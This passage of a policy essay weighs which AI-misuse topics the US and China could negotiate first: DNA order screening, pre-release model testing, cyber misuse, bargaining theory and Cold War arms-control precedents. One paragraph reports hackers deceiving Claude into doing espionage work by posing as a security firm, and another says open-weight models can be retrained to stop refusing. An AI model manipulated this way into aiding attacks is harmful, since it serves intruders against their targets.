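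Chinese developers have begun to say similar things. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November that models' cyber ability, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a point where people could use it to do harm (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

On 16 October 2026, Beijing also published draft export controls on 40 technologies, and the draft would prohibit the export of specified techniques for modifying pathogens, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Exporters have had to register the listed technologies since that day, although the rules are not yet final. The proposed ban is better evidence of concern than a sentence in a framework, but it would keep dangerous techniques from foreigners while doing little about a laboratory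 inside China.

### What the two governments could agree on

Screening synthetic DNA may be the best place to start. Laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and careful companies check both the order and the customer before shipping. The two governments could require every supplier in their countries to make these checks. They could also warn each other about suspicious customers, since someone an American supplier turns away may try a Chinese one.

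Screening works the same way whichever AI model a terrorist has consulted, and it would still help if a dangerous open-weight model were already in circulation. It also addresses how a person gets materials, which Hong and colleagues left out of their trial.

The two countries could build on some shared practice in screening orders for synthetic DNA. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen orders voluntarily, has included Chinese as well as Western companies. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen. Both governments already publish lists of dangerous pathogens, so they could agree on a basic list without revealing much. With each other's consent, they could also check compliance by having trusted parties place harmless test orders.

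Sharing customer records would be harder. The Pentagon lists BGI, one of China's largest genetics companies, as a Chinese military company, and American suppliers would hesitate to tell such a firm who their customers are. Officials from the two governments could instead limit the exchange to the names of customers whom suppliers had refused. Bessent and He's trade teams would need help from health and science agencies, because screening rules apply to biotechnology companies, not AI developers.

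A second possible agreement could have each government require its developers to test new models for biological uplift before release and to report that they had done so. The tests are hard to share safely, but Hong and colleagues' method avoids much of this problem because its tasks were harmless substitutes, and an advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts approved publication. A Chinese laboratory could run a similar trial with Chinese models, and specialists from the two countries could compare the success rates. An eight-week trial would be too slow for every new model, but an occasional one would show whether the quicker tests are reliable.

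Trump would probably accept only light requirements. After Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reported, but he ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

### The open-weight problem

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous questions, close a suspicious customer's account and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. After it publishes the parameters, it can do none of these things, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. Any safeguard must therefore come before publication. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test the model and withhold it if the results are bad enough.

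Leaving material out is the mildest of these measures. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving out offensive cyber material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but is "not perfect". Doing the same with biological material could also make a model less useful to the many scientists who study pathogens to cure diseases.

Chinese companies have the most business to lose from strict limits, but China's approach is changing. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change, as Chinese models caught up with the best American ones. By November, Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the parameters, and Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models. Z.ai carried out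 security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. All these steps concern cyberattacks, and Ding and Anderson mention no comparable ones for biology.

The October draft covers 23 AI technologies and would restrict the deployment abroad of models that contain them, but not access through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). That distinction makes sense for safety because the company keeps control of a model that customers use online. But open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, and the controls would not apply to technology that is already public, according to Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*. So Beijing still seems to want its companies to publish most of their models.

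An American proposal to limit open-weight models would also look self-interested. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of copying abilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Whether or not it improved biosecurity, limiting the publication of model weights would hurt the same four companies and help the American ones that charge for access.

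Negotiators would probably make more progress on a requirement to test models before publication than on a limit on publication. The requirement could apply equally to American developers of open-weight models. A government could still ignore a bad result, though foreign specialists could discover that after the model was published.

### Why biology is still a sensitive subject

Cooperation against terrorists is harder when each government suspects the other of secret biological work. For years the US State Department has raised concerns in its arms control compliance reports about Chinese military research with possible weapons uses. It has also said that the United States lacked the information to tell whether China had eliminated a biological weapons programme that American officials believe it once had. China denies ever having had such a programme and has often demanded that the United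 States explain its military laboratories abroad.

The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 makes it harder for the two countries to discuss the biological misuse of AI. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that the pandemic more likely began with a laboratory accident than with natural infection. China rejected that view, and in an April 2025 white paper its government suggested that the virus might have appeared in the United States earlier than officially reported. If American officials proposed talks about AI and dangerous pathogens, Chinese officials could suspect another attempt to investigate the laboratories in Wuhan.

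The Biological Weapons Convention can't settle these suspicions because it has no inspection system. China says it wants a binding system, which the United States has opposed since 2001. Inspection would be difficult anyway, since much of the equipment and research used to make vaccines can also be used to make weapons.

In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work, and more than a year later there is no public sign that anyone has built it. Bessent did not include it among the aims he set out for the AI dialogue in November 2026. AI might help inspectors search research papers, trade records and satellite images for anything unusual. But it could not show what was happening inside a closed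 laboratory, and Beijing would have little reason to trust an American model's conclusions about that.

A first agreement should therefore not cover state laboratories. Rules for DNA suppliers and AI developers would leave the two governments' old accusations against each other unresolved, but would still reduce the danger from terrorists. The talks could turn into an argument about the past if a negotiator raises Wuhan or Fort Detrick, the American army's biological research centre.

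### Criminal hacking and state hacking

Both governments fear criminals with good hacking tools. After Mythos exposed serious software weaknesses, the US Treasury worked with the eleven largest American banks to fix the ones in their systems, according to AsiaOne. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson reported. Xi raised telephone fraud with Trump in Shenzhen. Gangs that use AI to imitate a relative's voice or write convincing messages rob people in both countries, which benefits neither government.

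Hacking by governments is different because each government wants to hack the other and to stop the other from hacking it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The hackers had deceived the model by pretending to work for a legitimate security company.

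Chinese officials rejected the accusation and said China opposes hacking. Some independent security researchers complained Anthropic had published too little evidence for others to check its claims. Beijing also accuses the United States of hacking. A month earlier, its Ministry of State Security had accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into China's national time service.

Neither government is likely to give up such spying. Even in their 2015 cyber agreement they renounced only the theft of commercial secrets, so AI talks that began with "cyberattacks" in general would start with an activity both consider useful. Limiting the talks to criminals would be difficult because private contractors sometimes hack for governments, as leaked files from the Chinese company i-Soon showed in 2024. Criminals and spies also use the same skills, and a model that finds a flaw for a bank to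 repair can find it for either of them.

China's draft export controls would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Global Times gives AI that produces and alters malicious code as an example and presents the ban as a way to stop dangerous technology from spreading. Charles Li, an analyst at TeamT5, a company that tracks hackers in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly treats these abilities as "strategic assets". Both explanations could be true, because an export ban makes it harder for foreign criminals to get the tools but leaves the Chinese state free to use them.

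Secrecy is another obstacle. The most useful warning about a cyberattack often identifies the software flaw involved, but intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret so that they can exploit them. China also requires companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within two days. An American agency that warned Beijing about a flaw would have to assume that Chinese hackers might use it before everyone had installed the patch.

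Even a public warning can become part of the rivalry. Xiao recalls that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. American officials have considered extra security reviews for Chinese models. Each government can defend its own warning as a precaution and see the other's as an attack on its companies.

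### The attacks on French refrigerators

Attacks in the autumn of 2026 show how hard it is to distinguish the roles of criminals, governments and AI models. On 11 October hackers targeted commercial refrigerators at about 700 sites across France, most of them supermarkets, overriding temperature controls and causing at least 15 fires, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. A second wave in November hit more than 100 establishments in several European countries and affected refrigerators at French blood banks.

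At first it was unclear who had carried out the attack. On 9 November French officials blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which they said had worked through groups posing as vigilante hackers. They cited the computers used in the attack, its resemblance to the unit's earlier operations, and traces of Farsi. If they are right, what looked like private sabotage was an operation by a state that had been at war with the United States since February. An agreement limited to non-state misuse would have applied to the attack only while it appeared to be the work of private hackers.

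Three days later Bessent said of the attack, "That was a Chinese model," and called it the worst of all worlds, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. He said Chinese models are dangerous because they lack guardrails. He offered no public technical evidence, as Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, pointed out in Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*. Hu accused Washington of looking for another pretext to suppress China's AI industry. His reply appeared in a state newspaper and did not come from a ministry.

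AI may not have mattered much in the attack. Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that the attack seemed easy to carry out, and the company behind many of the refrigerators said that several were obsolete or ran outdated software. The hackers may still have used a Chinese model, but if it was an open-weight model running on their own computers, its developer could not have stopped them and might never have known.

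On 20 November Bessent extended the charge to every AI-based attack, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. The 2025 espionage campaign, in which the hackers used Claude, is a counterexample, as is the Hugging Face break-in. Chinese officials who expect him to blame Chinese companies for every attack will have little reason to tell him when one of their models goes wrong.

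The attacks worried the Chinese government too. On 28 October, two weeks before Bessent spoke, the Ministry of State Security used them to warn the public that hackers can now damage physical equipment. It advised people to use strong passwords and keep industrial controls off the open internet. An American agency could have published almost the same advice. The two governments could exchange this kind of information without deciding who attacked France or which model they used.

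### How the two topics compare

DNA screening would be a better topic for a first agreement than cyber misuse in general. If the two governments also want a cyber topic, AI-assisted fraud by private gangs would be sensible, because the governments could share information about scams and suspects without discussing their own hacking.

| | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do both governments fear it? | Yes, though the help that current AI gives a terrorist is uncertain | Yes, from criminals and from each other |
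| Does either gain from it? | No, but limits on open-weight models would cost Chinese companies more than American ones | Not from fraud or extortion, but both gain from their own hacking |
| Can they act without revealing secrets? | Largely for DNA screening, less so for tests of models | Yes for general advice and fraud cases, rarely for software flaws |
| Can each see whether the other acts? | Partly, through practice DNA orders and tests of published models, but not inside state laboratories | Partly for arrests and published models, but seldom for state hacking |

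## Whether easy agreements make hard ones easier

Many people who want the United States and China to start by agreeing to screen orders for synthetic DNA hope that this would make agreements on chips or drones easier to reach. Others think an early agreement would use up concessions that the two governments will need for harder topics. Political scientists, psychologists and economists have debated this since the 1940s, and they disagree mainly about how one agreement affects the next.

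### Spillover in Europe

David Mitrany, a British scholar, made the optimistic case in *A Working Peace System* in 1943. He thought governments would make little progress if they began with sovereignty or a world constitution. He wanted them to set up separate agencies for practical jobs such as running railways, shipping and aviation. Each agency would include whichever countries the job required. He expected that as people came to depend on more of these agencies, their countries would have less reason to fight.

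In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the American political scientist Ernst Haas explained how cooperation might spread from one subject to another. He studied six countries that had put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1952. A common market for steel works badly if each country sets its own freight rates and taxes, so companies, trade unions and officials who gained from the market had reason to press for common rules on related subjects. Haas called this spillover. In 1957 the same six countries signed treaties on a general common market and on atomic energy.

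European cooperation spread from coal to other economic subjects but not to defence. In 1954 the French parliament blocked a plan for a joint European army. Ernst Haas, who had helped develop theories of regional integration, wrote in the 1970s that they were becoming obsolete.

If Haas was right about the mechanism, an agreement on DNA screening would lead first to cooperation on whatever else screening needs to work. Officials would want to know which customers foreign suppliers had refused, and perhaps whether an AI model had helped those customers. That could lead them to test models before publication. It would not lead them to chip sales, because screening DNA doesn't require American chips. *The Role of Issues in Negotiation*, a review of experiments and case studies, distinguishes substantive links between issues from tactical ones. Screening has a substantive link to model tests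 but only a tactical link to chip controls, which exists if a negotiator refuses to settle one without the other.

The United States and China also lack the pressure groups that Haas found in Europe. DNA suppliers may want common rules, but they have no reason to lobby for a chip deal. The White House objects to "global governance" and will not set up a common authority with China.

### Osgood's graduated steps

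Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, thought that governments could build trust through actions before they signed anything. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed that the United States reduce tension with the Soviet Union roughly like this:

1. Announce a small conciliatory step in advance and explain its purpose.
2. Invite the other side to respond with a step of its own choosing, but don't make the announced step depend on a response.
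3. Carry out the step on schedule, in a way the other side can check.
4. Keep going for a while even without a response.
5. Take larger steps if the other side reciprocates, and resist firmly if it tries to exploit them.

Throughout, the United States would keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, so no single step could be disastrous.

Matt Sheehan's proposed "parallel" exchange of testing methods is similarly unconditional. But Osgood wanted steps that made the other side feel less threatened. A presentation on sandboxes would hardly do that for Beijing, though a pause in new chip controls might.

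Washington seems to have tried something like this already by quietly delaying chip rules before summits. Osgood would probably have considered those delays wasted. Washington did not invite a response or announce the delays, so Beijing could not tell whether they were a gesture or the result of a dispute within the American cabinet. A public promise to issue no new chip rules for sixty days would be much clearer. It would also give critics in Congress something to attack, which may be why Trump prefers to delay quietly.

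### Starting small

*Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson 2002) models two partners who don't know whether they can trust each other. They jointly decide how much is at stake at each point in their relationship, and each then decides separately whether to cooperate or betray the other. In the best arrangements, they generally begin with low stakes and raise them over time. An untrustworthy partner soon betrays the other, while little is at stake. Two trustworthy partners can make this work however pessimistic they are about each other at the start, which is encouraging for Washington and Beijing.

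But the stakes must not rise too fast. Suppose a government could gain 1 point by cheating this year or 10 points by cheating next year. If it plans to cheat at all, it will behave well this year and wait, unless it values a point next year at less than a tenth of a point this year. Good behaviour on a small topic is therefore weak evidence of trustworthiness if a much bigger topic comes next. Watson's earlier paper, *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), examined partners who can reopen their plan, as governments can. In that case untrustworthy partners take longer to reveal themselves.

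Watson's argument supports starting with a small agreement, but not necessarily an easy one. Keeping an agreement shows that a partner is trustworthy only if the partner could have gained by cheating. People recommend DNA screening as a first topic partly because neither government would gain by breaking the agreement. So if China complied, Washington would learn little about whether Beijing would keep a promise on autonomous weapons. It would still learn whether Chinese ministries can carry out what their leaders promise, which is useful.

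Both sides would learn more from a small start on the contested topic itself. Washington could slightly raise the November rule's limit on rented computing power for Chinese developers that let outsiders test their models, and lower it again if the developers cheated. Each government would risk a small amount of something it cares about.

Watson suggested in a research grant summary that a country may show that it is willing to keep a treaty by offering concessions on an unrelated issue. An easy agreement on pathogens could do this if it contained a real concession. For example, Beijing could let foreign specialists place test orders with Chinese DNA suppliers, even though the results might embarrass the suppliers.

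### Why each side wants a different first issue

Economists who study agendas focus more on leverage than on trust. *The importance of the agenda in bargaining* (Fershtman, 1990) models two sides that settle several issues one after another and disagree about which matter most. In the model, nothing takes effect until every issue is settled. The order of the issues can change who gets what, and the result may be worse for both sides than another deal they could have made.

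Suppose Washington cares most about pathogens and Beijing about chips, and they settle pathogens first. Washington then can't benefit from the pathogen agreement until the chip talks finish. Delay hurts it more than it hurts Beijing, so it gives way on chips to get the whole package signed. Each side would therefore prefer to start with the issue that matters more to the other.

By that logic Washington should want to start with chips, but it does not, probably because American officials expect each agreement to take effect separately. If DNA screening begins as soon as the two governments agree on it, Washington gets what it wants and can wait on chips as long as it likes. So when officials argue about the order of topics, they are partly arguing about when each agreement takes effect.

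Busch and Horstmann (2002), in *The game of negotiations*, describe two views on when early agreements should take effect. Some negotiators want them to take effect at once, so that a dispute over a few issues can't hold up agreement on many. Others want to keep them open, because a new concession on a settled issue can help to win agreement on a contentious one. *On efficient procedures for multi-issue negotiation* finds that negotiating all issues as a single package is better for each party than taking them one after another or in parallel but separately, in a model where each side has a deadline that the other doesn't know. These results apply to negotiators who can work out every possible trade, which would be hard for two governments that have not yet settled an agenda.

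### A worked illustration

In an example with invented numbers, the shared issue is worth 3 points to Washington and 1 to Beijing, while the contested issue is worth 1 to Washington and 3 to Beijing. A government earns the full value of an issue if it gets all its terms, half if the two governments split the difference, and nothing if they fail to agree.

If Washington and Beijing split both issues equally, each earns 2 points. Each earns 3 under a package deal that gives Washington its terms on the shared issue and Beijing its terms on the contested one.

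But a package is harder to negotiate. If a package worth 6 points to the two sides together succeeds 40% of the time, its expected value is 0.4 × 6, or 2.4 points. Suppose separate talks succeed 90% of the time on the shared issue and 30% of the time on the contested one, and each success is worth 2 points to the two sides together. Their expected value is (0.9 × 2) + (0.3 × 2), also 2.4 points.

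Separate talks are better if success on the shared issue raises the chance of agreement on the contested issue from 30% to 50%, but the package is better if success lowers that chance to 10%. In both cases, the chance stays at 30% if the two sides fail to agree on the shared issue.

| Route | Chance of settling the contested issue | Washington's expected points | Beijing's expected points | Joint total |
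| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Package | 40% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| Separate talks, no effect | 30% | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| Separate talks, early success helps | 48% | 1.59 | 1.17 | 2.76 |
| Separate talks, early success hurts | 12% | 1.41 | 0.63 | 2.04 |

In every row of the table, Washington does better with separate talks and Beijing does better with the package, though Beijing's advantage is small when an early success helps. The two governments could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the agenda. This may partly explain why calls to deal with chip controls come mainly from the Chinese side.

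Spillover also matters less here than one might expect. To match separate talks, a package needs a 46% chance of success if spillover is helpful and 34% if it is harmful. Nobody knows the chance of a US-China package on AI succeeding to within 12 percentage points, so that uncertainty could easily matter more than whether spillover is helpful or harmful.

The joint total also doesn't show the difference in risk. The package leaves both governments with nothing 60% of the time, compared with 7% for separate talks. Someone who mainly wants to prevent an epidemic should prefer separate talks whatever happens to the contested issue, because separate talks settle the shared issue 90% of the time instead of 40%.

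### How an early success could backfire

An early agreement could make a harder one less likely later because it relieves the pressure to agree. Officials who fear a pathogen have a reason to fight their own colleagues over chip controls if China will not help without a concession on them. That reason weakens once China is already helping. The presidents may also feel that they have done enough, since they can already announce an agreement on AI.

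The other danger is that an early agreement leaves little to trade later. In the illustration, Beijing would give up its preferred terms on the shared issue in return for its terms on chips. If the two governments have already carried out an even compromise on the shared issue, Washington has half of what it wanted there, and Beijing has little left to offer for a chip deal.

A temporary agreement might avoid some of this. The two governments could start screening DNA orders at once but let the agreement lapse after a year unless both renewed it. Washington would get protection immediately, and Beijing would still have something to bargain with. But Beijing could threaten to stop screening whenever it wanted concessions on chips. That threat would be only partly credible, because China would lose protection too.

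### Hard bargaining and enforcement

Trust and leverage both affect whether two governments reach an agreement, but the governments also have to keep it. Fearon criticised political scientists for treating reaching and keeping agreements as separate problems in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). In his model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, each holding out for the one it prefers. They then carry out the deal, and each is tempted to cheat.

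Political scientists often call the weight that governments give to later gains and losses the "shadow of the future". Agreements are easier to enforce when governments give the future more weight, because a government that cheats today loses years of cooperation. Enforcement is also easier when governments can detect cheating quickly, would gain little from it, and would lose a lot if cooperation ended. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce between equally powerful states, because the side with the worse terms has more reason to break them.

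But a long shadow makes the bargaining harder. If the better deal is worth *x* a year to a state and the worse one *y*, and the state discounts the future at a rate *r*, holding out successfully is worth

(*x* − *y*) / *r*

A difference of 1 point a year is worth 10 points in total at a discount rate of 10%, and 50 points at a rate of 2%. Patient governments therefore have more to gain and less to lose by waiting for the other side to give in.

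Fearon gives an example in which the better deal is 20% better than the worse one and governments discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the slowest outcome the model allows, they wait one year on average and agree within a year about 63% of the time. If the discount rate falls to 2% and nothing else changes, his formula gives an average wait of five years.

A successful agreement on pathogens could make an eventual chip agreement more durable but also delay it by years. If the first agreement convinced both governments that their AI dialogue would last, they would find a chip agreement easier to enforce. But they would also have more reason to fight over its terms, since they would expect to be bound by them for longer.

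Trade talks fit this pattern fairly well. Fearon notes that in the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967 only when the American negotiators' authority was about to expire. He argues that the governments bargained so hard because they expected the agreement to bind them. The model predicts quicker agreement when cooperation will be useful only briefly, as when central banks intervene together to steady a currency. This is another argument for a one-year deal on DNA screening or a short trial of looser limits on rented computing power.

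Fearon also explains why a good record on early agreements can mislead. Governments seldom negotiate seriously over promises they don't expect to be able to enforce, so the agreements they sign tend to be enforceable, and they may keep them for that reason alone. If Washington and Beijing keep three easy agreements and then fail on drones, the reason may be that drone software is much harder to inspect, rather than that the easy agreements failed to build trust.

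Fearon acknowledges that the model has an important limit because it allows only two possible deals. Real negotiators can usually offer something in between. When many compromises are possible, bargaining theory does not clearly show whether patience causes delay. Chip controls allow many compromises because Washington can adjust the amount of computing power, the type of chip and the length of a licence.

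### What happened in the laboratory

Experiments can at least show whether people do better when they can trade one issue for another. The largest study here, *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023), tested 930 people at the University of Valencia in Spain, 510 of them in the six main versions of the experiment. A buyer and a seller bargained by computer over up to three items. Each item had a random value to the buyer and a random cost to the seller, so only about half were worth trading. After the first minute, the talks had a 4% chance of collapsing every ten seconds.

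Some pairs could make offers on bundles of items, while others had to price each item separately. The researchers also varied what the bargainers knew. Some knew nothing about the other person's values, some knew the total gain available but not which items it came from, and some knew everything.

Bundling helped most when people knew only the total. For items with a small gain from trade, people who could bundle agreed 72% of the time, compared with 54% for those who could not. The whole difference came from negotiations in which more than one item was worth trading. When people knew nothing or everything about each other's values, bundling made no significant difference to how often they agreed.

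It also made little difference to the overall result. In all six versions, people achieved between 75% and 82% of the possible gains, and the differences could have been due to chance. More information even made agreement less likely on the most valuable items. People who knew nothing about the other side's values agreed on these items 91% of the time, compared with 79% for those who knew everything about them. The better-informed bargainers argued more about fair shares and took more risks by delaying.

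People usually opened with offers on single items and turned to bundles later. Bochet and colleagues advise against starting with single items, because an early deal on one item leaves less to combine with the others. This is the best experimental support for a package, though bundling had a clear advantage in only one of the three information conditions. Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, also found that people can reach efficient deals when they know the total gain but not which items it comes from, provided the rules allow a wide enough range of offers.

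Older experiments with small groups support the same conclusion. In *Negotiation in small groups*, Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) had groups of three negotiate three issues, each with five possible settlements. Groups that took the issues one by one were less likely to reach mutually beneficial agreements than groups that considered packages. Groups that took the issues one by one and decided by majority vote did worst. Washington and Beijing can't outvote each other, so they might lose less by taking issues one by one.

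Weingart, Bennett and Brett (1993), in *The Impact of Consideration of Issues and Motivational Orientation On Group Negotiation*, compared the two approaches in groups of four. In their first study, with a sample of 84, groups that considered the issues together reached better outcomes and were more likely to agree. The higher likelihood of agreement casts doubt on the assumption in the illustration above that packages fail more often than easy issues do.

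A package can also become too big to handle. Two experiments in *Structuring success* compared negotiating many issues at once with negotiating them in smaller sets. *Structuring success* concludes that smaller sets can produce better joint outcomes, because people can keep track of the issues and still make trades within each set. In the AI talks, one set could cover DNA screening and model tests, and another chip licences and rented computing power. These sets would be manageable, but they would separate the issues that supporters of linkage most want to trade for each other.

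### From price bargaining to diplomacy

The Valencia participants earned an average of 28 euros for a session of about two hours. They bargained anonymously, could not talk to each other, and had no parliament or army to satisfy. They knew exactly what each item was worth to them, whereas members of the American cabinet disagree about what chip controls are worth to the United States.

The experiment by Bochet and colleagues also could not test the main question about spillover, which is whether keeping one agreement makes the next one easier. The computer randomly matched participants with new, anonymous partners in each round, so nobody could build a reputation. It also carried out every deal automatically, so nobody could cheat. Participants who had to price items separately could still discuss all three at the same time. The experiment therefore measured the value of being able to combine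 issues.

Some bargaining habits do seem to carry over from the laboratory. The participants often met the other person's last offer halfway. Bochet and colleagues point out that other researchers have found the same pattern in eBay sales, used-car and housing deals, and tariff negotiations between governments. This makes it more plausible that officials bargain somewhat like other people once they start exchanging offers, but it doesn't show which issue they should discuss first.

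Brad LeVeck and colleagues reported in 2014 that 102 people with long experience in policy and business rejected low offers more often than students did, even though rejection left them with nothing. Experienced officials might likewise reject an easy first agreement that they consider unfair. In the illustration, an equal split of the shared issue gives Washington 1.5 points and Beijing 0.5, so Chinese officials might turn it down even though China would gain from it.

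## What Soviet-American arms control shows about order

Soviet-American arms control is a more realistic test than laboratory bargaining. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over weapons for three decades while aiming thousands of nuclear warheads at each other, and several times they settled part of a problem and postponed the rest. If easy agreements make hard ones easier, the two sides should have settled the rest fairly soon afterward, and partly because of the earlier agreement.

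### The hotline and the partial test ban, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963, in the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), their governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline between the two capitals "for use in time of emergency". Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped "more encompassing measures" would follow.

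A treaty on nuclear tests followed within seven weeks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been trying for years to ban all tests, but they could not agree on inspections. Experts doubted that instruments could reliably detect a secret underground explosion, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Moscow regarded that as spying and would allow two or three inspections at most. On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew this offer but stopped insisting that a treaty cover every kind of test, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

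Leaving out underground tests also removed the need for inspectors. Negotiators in Moscow then took only 12 days to agree to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August.

Khrushchev changed his position 12 days after the hotline agreement, but the hotline probably had little to do with it. He had already accepted a proposal for talks in Moscow, which Kennedy announced on 10 June. The Western governments had long favoured a partial ban as a second-best solution, according to diplomats' recollections in ADST (2016), an American oral history archive. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis is a simpler explanation for both agreements.

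Underground testing increased after the treaty, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1974 to limit the size of underground explosions, but they did not sign a comprehensive ban until 33 years after the limited one, on 24 September 1996 (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). The comprehensive ban has never entered into force.

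The partial ban may even have delayed the full one. Radioactive fallout had alarmed people around the world, and they had much less reason to protest once the tests moved underground. But the partial ban was still worth having, because people stopped breathing in fallout from American and Soviet tests.

### Biological weapons without chemical ones, 1972

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and many governments wanted any new treaty to cover both. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately in 1968, according to The Trench (2018), a website on chemical and biological disarmament. In July 1969 the British disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, presented a draft that would also ban producing and possessing biological weapons. According to Hansard, the record of the British parliament, he called it "a significant step towards the complete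 elimination" of both kinds of weapon, and Lord Brockway, who welcomed the draft, asked in the House of Lords whether it was still necessary to separate the two.

Separating biological from chemical weapons made agreement easier mainly because the United States was using chemicals in Vietnam, including herbicides and tear gas. When the UN General Assembly implicitly criticised this in 1969, only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against the resolution, as Wright recounts. Biological weapons had few defenders by then. President Richard Nixon gave them up in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning both kinds together but dropped that demand in 1971.

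Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. It commits its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, but within two weeks the Soviet Union and the United States were quarrelling about those negotiations. CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* includes a headline from that month, "Russian Charges U.S. U.K. Stall On Chemical Ban".

The Soviet Union faced no inspections under the convention and secretly broke it. In the 1970s it built up a large biological weapons programme, partly inside an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

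The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in January 1993, nearly 21 years after the biological one. The postponed treaty is the stronger of the two because it provides for routine inspections and short-notice visits to sites that another member considers suspicious. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the biological convention, saying it would endanger "national security and confidential business information" (Dando and Whitby, 2025).

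Negotiating biological weapons before chemical ones, as Britain proposed, produced a treaty much earlier than negotiating both together probably would have. But it also left biological weapons with weaker rules, which governments have never managed to strengthen. Similarly, if American and Chinese officials leave checks on suppliers out of an agreement on screening DNA orders so they can finish sooner, they may find it hard to add them later.

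### Missile defences and offensive missiles, 1969 to 1972

President Lyndon Johnson announced at the signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968 that Moscow had agreed to discuss limits on strategic weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. These were chiefly the long-range nuclear weapons that the two countries could use against each other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably the closest Cold War precedent for starting with a shared risk, because neither superpower wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

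Raymond Garthoff, who was executive secretary of the American delegation, attributes the timing to Soviet progress in missiles rather than to the spillover it seems to suggest. He writes in *SALT Treaties* that Moscow put off answering a December 1966 American proposal until May 1968, when it could see itself catching up in the number of missiles. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August then delayed the opening of the talks until November 1969.

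The talks soon stalled over two questions. Moscow wanted to count any weapon that could reach the other side's territory, including American bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers, but not its own medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. When that failed, it proposed settling missile defences first and postponing offensive weapons. Washington refused, because the Soviet Union was adding about 200 long-range missiles a year and a treaty on defences alone would have let it continue.

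Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, tried to break the deadlock in secret talks with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. On 9 January 1971 he offered to accept an agreement on defences if Moscow also committed to further work on offensive weapons, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. Senior American security officials knew nothing about it. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Kissinger telling a colleague about it over breakfast on 19 May, the day before the two governments announced the result.

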